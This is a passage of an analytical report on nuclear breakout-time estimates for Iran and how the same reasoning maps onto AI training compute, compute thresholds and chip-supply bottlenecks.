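Both critics and defenders of the JCPOA objected that a single bomb's worth of uranium is not a sensible goal for a state. FPRI argued that Iran would need to test its first device for anyone to believe in it, and the test would consume the material. Two bombs' worth would provide some deterrence if the test succeeded, but FPRI said North Korea's first two tests had failed, so even three might not be enough. The Arms Control Association made the same point and added that a single untested warhead would have to get through the region's missile defences.

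FPRI thought the two-month figure had frightened people into accepting a weak deal, since Iran was more than two months from a usable weapon. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, concluded that a real attempt would take longer than a year under the deal, which gave other governments a better chance of detecting and stopping it.

The Wisconsin Project estimated how long Iran would need to make fuel for five implosion warheads, the goal Iran set itself when it began working on nuclear weapons. In February 2020, Iran's 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges would have needed at least 2.3 months to make fuel for one bomb and at least 3.5 years for five. Five would have taken far more than five times as long because Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium was enough for only the first. Each of the other four would have required about 4,000 SWU starting from natural uranium, and the centrifuges could do only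 about 4,900 SWU a year. The Wisconsin Project therefore concluded that Iran could not quickly build an arsenal.

That conclusion depended on the stock at the time. With Lincy and Milhollin's 2025 figures of 96 SWU per weapon and 130 SWU a day, fuel for all five warheads would have taken about four days. Producing fuel for five bombs takes much longer than for one when the feed is mostly natural uranium, but only slightly longer when a state already holds several bombs' worth of uranium enriched to 60%.

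### From uranium gas to a weapon

According to the Arms Control Association, once Iran had enough weapons-grade gas for a bomb, it would still need several months or longer to convert the gas to a powder, make a metal core from it, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. The IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks covers only the time to make the metal components.

It is unclear how much of this work Iran has already done. The IAEA found that Iran ran a coordinated weapons programme between 1999 and 2003. According to the Wisconsin Project, that work included computer models of implosion, tests with high explosives, a neutron source to start the chain reaction and a design for fitting a spherical payload to the Shahab-3 missile. The Wisconsin Project sees ample evidence that Iran tried to perfect such parts, but no conclusive evidence that it succeeded.

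Albright and Burkhard give the best reply to the objection that having enough material for a weapon is not the same as having one. They agree that building the weapon could add substantial time, but argue that Iran would probably do this work at secret sites, where other governments might not notice it until a nuclear test. Enrichment at a declared plant is the last stage that inspectors can reliably see, so it makes sense to measure the time to that point and try to stop Iran before it gets there. On this view, breakout time is useful as a deadline for intervening, even though it is a poor estimate of when Iran would have a bomb.

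### Secret plants

A state could also enrich uranium at a site it has not declared, which analysts call a sneak-out. The Arms Control Association noted that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to take this route. According to the Wisconsin Project, no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and dashed for a weapon, probably because it would be caught early and might be attacked. The one-year figure therefore measured the time needed for a route that few experts expected Iran to take.

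The one-year figure still has some use. Declared plants look like an unattractive route to a bomb partly because breakout there is slow and visible, and the limits were meant to keep them that way. But the figure is little help in estimating how long a secret plant would take to produce enough material for one.

Fordow, built for about 3,000 centrifuges, was secret until its exposure in 2009. The Wisconsin Project considers that a plausible size for another secret plant. Such a plant could make fuel for one bomb from natural uranium in 3.2 months with IR-2m centrifuges at their nominal output, or in 1.6 months with IR-6 centrifuges at the output Iran claims for them. With either type, the plant would take up about 3,000 square metres, roughly the area of two ice-hockey rinks.

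A secret plant would also work much faster if Iran could feed it low-enriched uranium. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, pointed out that the IAEA could not verify the true capacity of a declared plant. An operator could therefore understate the capacity and make low-enriched uranium by running undeclared uranium through the spare machines between inspections.

Nobody outside Iran knew how many advanced centrifuges it had made. The JCPOA put six cascades of IR-2m machines into storage, but Iran had prepared the Natanz plant for twelve more, and Albright and Burkhard thought it illogical that Iran would have stopped making the machines while preparing the site for them. The deal's defenders relied on inspections to make up for this uncertainty. The JCPOA expanded Iran's reporting duties and gave the IAEA a right to inspect undeclared sites in good time. That should have made a secret plant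 riskier to build, but the effect can't be expressed in months of breakout time.

### How far the assumptions move the figure

The 12.4-month estimate for January 2016 assumes that Iran would reinstall only its stored IR-1s during a breakout. If it also reinstalled its 1,000 IR-2m machines, the same calculator gives seven to eight months, so a year was near the top of the plausible range. The US Department of Energy adopted the first assumption. Albright and Burkhard disagreed because the IR-2m was one of Iran's best machines and was available in large numbers. They write that senior officials privately acknowledged the assumption to one of them, but that the deal's advocates did not welcome discussing it publicly.

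Other inputs had similar effects:

- **Stock and machines.** The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would give Iran a breakout time of one year. Heinonen got seven to eight months for the same stock and slightly more machines.
- **Enrichment of the stock.** In February 2020 the IAEA reported part of Iran's uranium only as enriched up to 4.5%. Albright and Burkhard got 3.1 months by assuming an average of 4.5%, and 4.6 months by assuming 3.5% and adding time to set up the cascades.
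- **Size of the bomb.** Some experts think a moderately skilled team could manage with a core of 7 kg, less than half of what the Wisconsin Project assumes, if it accepted a yield slightly below Hiroshima's. Cochran had argued for cutting the IAEA's significant quantity by a factor of about eight.

Albright and Burkhard defend their figure as a credible worst case, not a best guess. They leave out many delays that Iran might face, because its engineers could also do better than expected.

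The trend over time holds up under most of these disputes. Their calculator gives 2.2 months just before the JCPOA took effect, so even the less favourable result for 2016 means that the deal more than tripled Iran's breakout time. It is much less certain that the breakout time ever reached twelve months, which is a more awkward problem for a negotiator who has to meet a threshold.

### After the June 2025 strikes

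All these estimates relied on IAEA inspectors to count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began its attacks that morning, so the visit never took place. Over twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

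Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the agency was telling member states it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". Since the attacks it has inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel, and those inspections provide no information about the missing stock.

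That stock is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The Associated Press noted that under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. By mid-November 2026 they had not seen it for seventeen months. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March that he believed a significant amount of it was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

Diplomats have said they believe the new plant is in the same tunnels, although one senior diplomat told Reuters that its whereabouts were unknown. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, and that it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not allowed an inspection. If the plant is in those tunnels and Iran's most highly enriched uranium is too, Iran might be able to enrich the uranium further without moving it out of the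 complex. But the plant may equally be an empty hall, or rubble. Although Iran has declared it, outsiders know little more about it than they would about a secret plant.

Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador to the IAEA said in September that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. That fear is plausible, since the United States and Israel had begun a second campaign in February 2026. President Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reported on 16 November that there was no verified evidence of Iran using the gap in inspections to advance towards a weapon, but with inspectors kept out there would probably be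 no verified evidence either way.

Some experts still estimate how long Iran would need to produce a bomb. In August 2026, the Hebrew edition of the Israeli news site Ynet cited professionals who thought it would take less than a year. Their estimate is an overall judgement about the programme, and it can't be checked by dividing separative work by enrichment capacity, because both numbers are missing.

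An analyst could fall back on the worst-case assumption that all of the 60% uranium is intact, Iran can reach it and some centrifuges work. The estimated breakout time would then be days or weeks. But the estimate would be the same whether Iran was digging out the uranium or leaving it buried, so analysts could no longer use it to warn of a change.

Breakout estimates vary widely without the worst-case assumptions. Goldston's single IR-6 cascade could finish in 25 days starting from the 60% stock, but would need about 20 months starting from 5% uranium and nearly six years from natural uranium. Ten cascades would take a tenth as long in each case, and the IAEA does not know whether Iran has ten, one or none.

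## Which quantities in AI correspond to separative work and a bomb's worth of material

Breakout time for uranium is the separative work needed to produce one significant quantity, divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do that work. Two published comparisons between uranium and AI disagree about which quantity in this calculation chips correspond to.

### Chips as centrifuges or chips as uranium

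Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, and enrichment turns yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. This comparison puts chips in the place of yellowcake, but Sastry and colleagues add in a footnote that chips do the processing and data is the material they process, which is why they also compare a chip to a centrifuge.

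Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium. They liken chip-making to enrichment and say compute affects an AI system's capability much as the quantity of fissile material affects a weapon's yield. They make the comparison mainly because they want to keep chips away from terrorist groups and small hostile states.

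In AI training, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a cluster that has finished training one model can start on another the next day. New chips must also run for weeks or months to produce a trained model, so breakout time is longer than the time needed to make enough of them. The uranium comparison fits someone who already has a trained model and needs hardware to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend partly on how many chips it has for running its AI systems, which would make a stock of chips a bit like a stock of warheads.

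The table extends the centrifuge comparison to the rest of the calculation. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Training data |
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Cascade | Cluster of chips on a fast network |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Separative work, in SWU | Arithmetic, in FLOP |
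| Output of a centrifuge, in SWU per year | Speed of a chip, in FLOP per second |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | Existing model that a developer can train further |
| Significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium | Weights from a training run of a stated size |
| Centrifuge factory | Chip factory |

The last row matters most for the calculation. Estimates for Iran rarely included centrifuge factories, because Iran already had thousands of centrifuges installed or in storage. For a party with too few chips, the calculation has to cover both making the chips and then running them.

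Sastry and colleagues also list differences that would matter to inspectors. Chips lack the radioactivity that helps border guards find uranium. But some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

### How long a training run takes

Let C be the size of the training run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation, the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve on average. The run takes

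T = C / (N × s × u)

For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 35% utilisation, this gives

T = 5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 165 days.

The 35% is an assumption, since developers seldom publish the figure. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and they break down. At 25% the run would take 231 days, and at 50% it would take 116. Outsiders also had trouble estimating the real output of Iran's centrifuges, which was well below their rating.

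The speed and utilisation also need to be based on the same number format. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and at about twice that on 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI uses to define the H100-equivalent. Combining the 8-bit speed with a utilisation measured against the 16-bit speed would give 83 days instead of 165. Confusing kilograms of uranium with kilograms of uranium hexafluoride causes the same kind of error in enrichment calculations.

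N should count only the chips that can work on the same training run. Separate enrichment plants can each contribute to a bomb's worth of uranium because their output can be combined. Two half-trained models can't be combined into a fully trained one, so chips at different sites count together only if the developer can train one model across those sites.

The training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 provides a rough check on the formula. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, cites a New York Times estimate that it took nearly 10²⁷ operations. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. If each of these Nvidia Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, the formula gives 132 days at 35% utilisation. That is plausible, since Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier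 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the most capable systems take months to train. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned plans for 400,000 chips, which could repeat the run in about a month if they were the same type.

Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Developers therefore have some choice over how long a run takes, and one with plenty of chips can make it much shorter. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, nearly enough to train another Grok 4. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, or one roughly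 every three hours.

The two stages can also overlap. At 35% utilisation, one H100 does about 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a month, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 540,000 chip-months. Suppose that a party starts with N chips and adds m more each month, putting each to work as it arrives. After T months it has accumulated

N × T + m × T² / 2 chip-months.

With no chips at the start and 20,000 arriving each month, the run would take 7.4 months. Waiting to start until 100,000 chips had arrived would take 10.4 months, including the wait. With 100,000 chips at the start and the same monthly supply, the run would take 3.9 months. These figures are optimistic because they assume that each new chip can join the run at once.

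### A FLOP is not quite a SWU

SWU measure how much separation a plant has achieved, so two plants that make the same products and tails from the same feed have done the same separative work, whatever machines they used. But two training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can produce models of very different quality, because FLOP measure how much arithmetic the chips have done.

In that respect a FLOP is more like a kilowatt-hour. A treaty that limited the electricity used for enrichment would have allowed about fifty times as much enrichment once states switched from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges, which need far less electricity per SWU.

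AI also has no equivalent of the value function, which is used to calculate how much separative work remains for a state that starts from partly enriched uranium. A developer that starts from someone else's model surely saves some compute, but nobody can calculate how much from the starting and finished models alone.

Even the count of operations depends on what the chips are doing. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that rates hardware for running finished models by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed. Memory and communication also matter in training, but there the formula can account for them through the utilisation.

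### Candidates for a significant quantity

Several governments have already set compute thresholds for the training runs that concern them. Belfield explains that they chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas regulators often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released. By 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP was becoming a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the US executive order that used this threshold, but California adopted the same one in a law later that year. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

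These thresholds determine which models get extra testing and reporting, and Belfield expected them to rise so that they would cover only a few systems at a time. They are poor indicators of when a model becomes dangerous. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, proposes a much lower limit. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. By the formula, 16 H100s would need about three weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly six years to reach the level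 at which training would be banned.

MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A non-profit, Open Athena, can now reach MIRI's own limit. In September 2026 its *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* announced an open run on chips donated by the foundation of Jensen and Lori Huang. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times MIRI's limit. Open Athena planned to finish this stage on 1 December, and about 900 H100s at 35% utilisation could do it by then.

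The table applies the formula to each candidate, again at 35% utilisation. The last column is for a facility about the size of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

| Candidate | FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 700,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft limit | 10²⁴ | 33 days | 3 days | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 11 months | 33 days | 3 days | 11 hours |
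| California's law | 10²⁶ | 9 years | 11 months | 33 days | 5 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 45 years | 4.5 years | 165 days | 24 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 91 years | 9 years | 11 months | 47 days |

Cochran thought the IAEA's significant quantity was about eight times too large. For the AI equivalent, the highest candidate is a thousand times the lowest, and that difference alone changes the breakout time for 100,000 chips from eight hours to eleven months.

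### Why the threshold moves

The IAEA still uses the figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 that its advisers proposed in 1977. The figure is a convention, but nuclear physics keeps it from changing much, because the critical mass depends on how uranium-235 nuclei absorb and release neutrons, which is fixed. A clever design can use less material, but only to a limited extent.

Nobody knows of a similar constant for AI, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If, for illustration, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ in a year. The breakout time for the same 100,000 chips would fall from 165 days to 55.

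A target tied to the largest current run would move the other way. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so in a year the same 100,000 chips would need more than two years to match the largest run. This moving target suits a government that fears falling behind, while a fixed target suits one that fears a particular capability, such as help with building biological weapons.

MIRI's draft includes ways to deal with moving thresholds. A technical body would test new models and update the FLOP limits, and in an emergency its director-general could change key limits for up to thirty days without approval. The draft also restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose systems. This restriction is drastic, but without something like it the limits would need constant revision. Sastry and colleagues expect less from compute controls, which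 they suggest may affect when and to whom a capability spreads, but not whether it does.

The published size of a run also leaves out some of the work. After the main run, called pretraining, developers keep training the model on narrower tasks, with feedback on its answers. This post-training can improve a model a great deal with comparatively little compute, which is presumably why MIRI's limit for it is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Developers also use compute on experiments before settling on a final design. Epoch AI tries to measure this by comparing what the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent on compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for models they released about three months later. If the final run took a third of the total, a party starting from scratch would need three times as long as the formula gives. A party that could copy a published recipe might skip most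 of the experiments.

Model weights are the most serious problem for the comparison. A state that learns how to design a bomb still needs the uranium, and Sastry and colleagues cite historical cases in which design information was not enough. Someone who obtains a model's weights does not need the compute used to train it, and running the model takes far less. If a developer publishes the weights, the breakout time for that model is the time it takes to download them. Theft could have the same result for a model whose developer kept the weights private.

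Any sensible threshold must therefore be above the capability of models that a party can download, because it makes no sense to measure how long the party would need to train one of those. That minimum is rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten. On a test of 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of success, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about half. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards,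 so the comparison is with the most those models could do. A breakout figure for cyberattack capability would be useful only for the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, which Woodward and Rogoyski think is narrowing.

A developer can also copy a model in part through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers to get some of the benefit of the stronger one's training. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models. If so, DeepSeek's own runs used less compute than it took to create its models' capabilities. The nearest equivalent in enrichment would be a state secretly buying low-enriched uranium, but that would leave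 the seller with less of it.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

Compute still matters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. They say the scaling laws behind this correlation, which describe how performance improves with compute, have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. They also point out that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, which suggests that clever methods are not a good substitute for compute.

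The correlation supports a breakout threshold less strongly than it seems to. Even a rough relationship produces a high correlation across fifteen orders of magnitude, but the choice between California's 10²⁶ and GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ spans only one. Methods have also improved as compute has grown, so they may account for some of the gains in a long historical series. When developers don't disclose enough, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but those estimates can't be used to show that compute predicts scores.

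Compute still seems useful for comparing rivals at the same moment. If two developers know roughly the same methods, the one with ten times the compute has a real advantage, and better methods increase what it can do too. Compute is therefore a better guide to who could lead than to when a model becomes dangerous. Belfield admits that his proposals, which rely on compute thresholds, would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced.

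### Counting something that isn't a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg object to the whole approach, arguing that arms control's "count-and-cap" logic suits weapons and that applying it to a general-purpose technology is a category error. The same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say countries really compete over chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which lends itself to inspections or ceilings. An end note says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, that Dodge and Hochberg edited it, and that the ideas came out of a conversation between one of them and Claude.

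The objection would also rule out much of what the IAEA does, since uranium enrichment isn't a weapon either. Inspectors count centrifuges and weigh uranium in an industry that mostly makes reactor fuel because the same machines could make bomb material. Breakout time measures how quickly a plant could make enough material for a bomb if its owner decided to, so it doesn't depend on knowing what the plant is doing today.

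Two of the four items on Dodge and Hochberg's list are also fairly easy to measure. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by time, and electricity use is metered. Their policy would need both counts, or something like them, because they want strict American and allied controls on chips, on access to chips through cloud services and on chips already abroad. They concede that the industrial chokepoints are real but complain that governments police them badly, citing a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through the cloud. Cloud access complicates a breakout calculation, since N would have to include chips that a party rents in other countries, whereas a state can't rent centrifuges over the internet.

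Their objection is stronger against the word "cap". Iran could tolerate limits on enrichment because its one power reactor ran on Russian fuel, so it had little immediate need for the capacity it gave up. Civil and military material were also clearly distinct, since reactors of that type don't need uranium anywhere near 90%. Neither condition holds for AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that highly capable models have a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium, and chips that now serve customers may later be able to train a prohibited model.

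Negotiators with Iran worked backwards from a breakout time of one year. If the same were done for AI, and breakout meant training another Grok 4 at 35% utilisation, a party could have only about 45,000 H100-equivalents. The cap would be about 9,000 for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 91 for one at MIRI's limit. The New Carlisle site has about 700,000, and the H20 chips that China has bought add up to about 224,000. No major government is likely to give up that much of its computing industry to lengthen a breakout time. An agreement would more probably leave the chips running under some form of monitoring, and the breakout time would then depend on how many chips were unmonitored and how quickly a party could make more.

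## From wafers, memory and packaging to accelerators per month

To make an accelerator, a party needs working processor dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and capacity on an advanced packaging line. Extra supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so monthly output is limited by whichever is enough for the fewest accelerators.

### The output formula

Let W be the number of wafers a factory finishes each month, g the number of usable dies on each wafer and n the number of dies in one accelerator. Let M be the number of memory stacks delivered each month and h the number of stacks in one accelerator. Let K be the number of packages that the packaging lines can start in a month, and y the packaging yield, the share of those packages that work. Monthly output A is then

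A = y × min(W × g / n, M / h, K)

where min means the smallest of the three numbers in the brackets.

The final count of accelerators must be multiplied by the packaging yield, because a failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts these as lost when it works backwards from chip sales to the components that chipmakers used. It puts the yield at 95 to 99% for the version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging that Nvidia uses for the H100. It assumes a somewhat lower yield for the newer version, which joins the two processor dies of a Blackwell chip.

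Most of the inputs are simple counts, but the number of usable dies per wafer is harder to work out, and outsiders know it less well.

### Usable dies per wafer

The H100's processor die has an area of 814 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², which would be enough for 86.8 dies if no silicon went to waste. But the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so many of the dies around the edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts a term for this loss, where d is the wafer's diameter and a the area of the die:

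Dies per wafer = π × d² / (4a) − π × d / √(2a)

For the H100 this is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. Epoch AI also treats the outermost 3 mm of the wafer as unusable, which would reduce the number to about 60.

Defects then ruin some of the candidates. If they fall at random with an average density of D per square centimetre, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−a × D), with the area now in square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per cm², a plausible figure for a mature process, the average H100 die has 0.81 defects. About 44% of the dies have none, or 28 per wafer. Real defects tend to cluster, so the formula slightly understates the yield. A common alternative, Murphy's model, gives 47%.

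Large dies use less of the wafer because they waste more space at its edge and are more likely to contain a defect. On the same assumptions, about 640 phone chips of 100 mm² would fit on a wafer, and 90% of them would be defect-free. Those defect-free chips would cover about 82% of the wafer, compared with 32% for defect-free H100 dies.

Nvidia can still sell many dies that have defects. The full design has 144 identical processing blocks and the standard H100 uses only 132, so Nvidia can switch off a block that contains a defect. This helps a great deal because about two thirds of the imperfect dies in the example have only one defect.

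The gain depends on how much of the die the blocks cover, because a defect anywhere else still ruins the die. The table assumes they cover half, which is a guess.

| Defects per cm² | Share of dies that are perfect | Perfect dies per wafer | Usable dies per wafer, with blocks switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 42 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 28 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | 28 |

Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50 to 85% for die yields in advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. At those yields, a wafer with 63 candidate H100 dies would produce about 32 to 54 usable ones. Chipmakers rarely publish yields, so an outsider who knew the exact number of wafers could still misjudge the number of usable dies by a large margin.

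### One month's output

Suppose that a party's factories finish 10,000 wafers of H100 dies in a month, with 28 usable dies on each. It also receives one million memory stacks, and its packaging lines have room for 250,000 packages. An H100 uses one processor die and five memory stacks. (The package has six stack positions, but only five are active.) The three flows are enough for the following numbers of accelerators:

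- **Dies:** 10,000 × 28 / 1 = 280,000
- **Memory:** 1,000,000 / 5 = 200,000
- **Packaging:** 250,000

Memory is the smallest, and with a packaging yield of 95% the party gets 190,000 accelerators.

Better die yields would not help this party, because memory limits its output. If it sold imperfect dies and got 42 from each wafer, it would have 420,000 dies a month but still only 190,000 accelerators. A quarter more memory would raise output to 237,500, but beyond that, more memory would not help until the party expanded its packaging lines.

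The party in the example also accumulates 80,000 spare dies a month, which it can store until it finds more memory. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Huawei was in roughly this position in 2025, with plenty of processor dies but too little memory for them.

The size of a packaging slot depends on the chip. CoWoS lines process whole wafers of interposers, and analysts give their capacity in wafers per month. Epoch AI estimates interposer size from the areas of its components, counting 11 by 11 mm for each memory stack. An H100's die and six stack positions cover about 1,540 mm², so at most about 29 H100s fit on a wafer, and 250,000 slots a month would take at least 8,600 packaging wafers. A Blackwell chip has two large dies and eight stacks, so only about 14 fit on a wafer.

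### The delay before the first accelerator

The formula gives a monthly rate for a supply chain that is already running. A party that starts with empty factories produces no accelerators for the first several months. An advanced wafer typically spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory because it waits in a queue before many of the several hundred steps. Epoch AI assumes that going from finished wafer to shipped accelerator takes about 10 more weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. This includes one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, and about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final tests.

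The first accelerators would therefore arrive 24 to 30 weeks, or about six months, after the factory started its first wafer. A factory can shorten the wait by moving urgent wafers to the front of every queue, but the processing steps still take weeks.

For a breakout estimate, this delay can matter more than the output rate. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 540,000 H100-months at 35% utilisation. If 190,000 new H100s arrived each month and each started work on arrival, the run would finish 2.4 months after the first delivery. A 24-week delay before that delivery brings the total to about 7.9 months. Doubling all three flows would only reduce it to 7.2 months. None of these figures includes the time to install the chips in a data centre.

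A supply chain that is already making AI chips has no such delay, because it already contains partly finished chips. If a factory starts 10,000 wafers a month and each takes 14 weeks, about 32,000 wafers are in progress. At 28 dies each, they will yield about 900,000 dies, enough to supply the packaging lines in the example for about three and a half months. These unfinished wafers are like a stock of low-enriched uranium because most of the waiting is already over.

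Companies can also hold large stocks of finished chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. By the training formula, those unsold chips could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about 24 days.

### What limited world output in 2025

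Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's packaging and memory supply went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon). A share close to 100% suggests that these companies were using all the supply they could get.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Late 2025 | 84% | 97% |

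On these figures, packaging limited production until early 2025, and memory limited it later in the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) draws the same conclusion. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 during 2025, while chips began to need much more memory. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell model, has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB on the H100.

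The argument that the main shortage switched from packaging to memory during 2025 depends on two uncertain quarterly estimates. Epoch AI considers its packaging estimate for early 2025 and its memory estimate for late 2025 especially sensitive to its assumptions about timing and inventories. For 2025 as a whole, the shares were about 87% of packaging and 90% of memory, too close to tell which was scarcer. Other evidence supports the switch, though. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make that year, and there were reports in mid-2025 that stocks were building up in the older version of CoWoS.

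Processor wafers were not the limit in 2025. The H100 is made with the 5 nm family of processes (the number labels a generation, and smaller numbers are newer). By Epoch AI's estimate, the world made about 640,000 wafers of this family in the last quarter of 2025, or 213,000 a month. If all of them had been used for H100s, they would have yielded about six million defect-free dies a month, but TSMC's packaging lines could have handled only about two million H100s a month. AI companies could also get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and computers.

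### What limited world output in 2026

Wafers became scarce in 2026 as the main AI chip designers moved to TSMC's newer 3 nm process. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) named 3 nm wafers as the dominant limit, with memory next and packaging "tight but easing". They expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

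The move affects the calculation because new chips use far more silicon. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000, would be enough for 0.7 million of Nvidia's new Rubin processors. That is six or seven per wafer, compared with 28 or more for the H100, partly because each Rubin has two very large dies. At that rate, the world's entire 3 nm wafer output in late 2025 would have been enough for about 950,000 Rubins a month. If a Rubin needs as much packaging capacity as a Blackwell, TSMC could have packaged about a million a month. On that assumption, wafer and packaging capacity were nearly in balance before subtracting the wafers used for phones.

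TSMC has good reason to keep wafer and packaging capacity in balance because, as Chiam and colleagues point out, it would gain nothing from packaging lines for which it has no wafers. A supply chain planned this way has little slack anywhere, so when one limit on production is removed, another takes its place.

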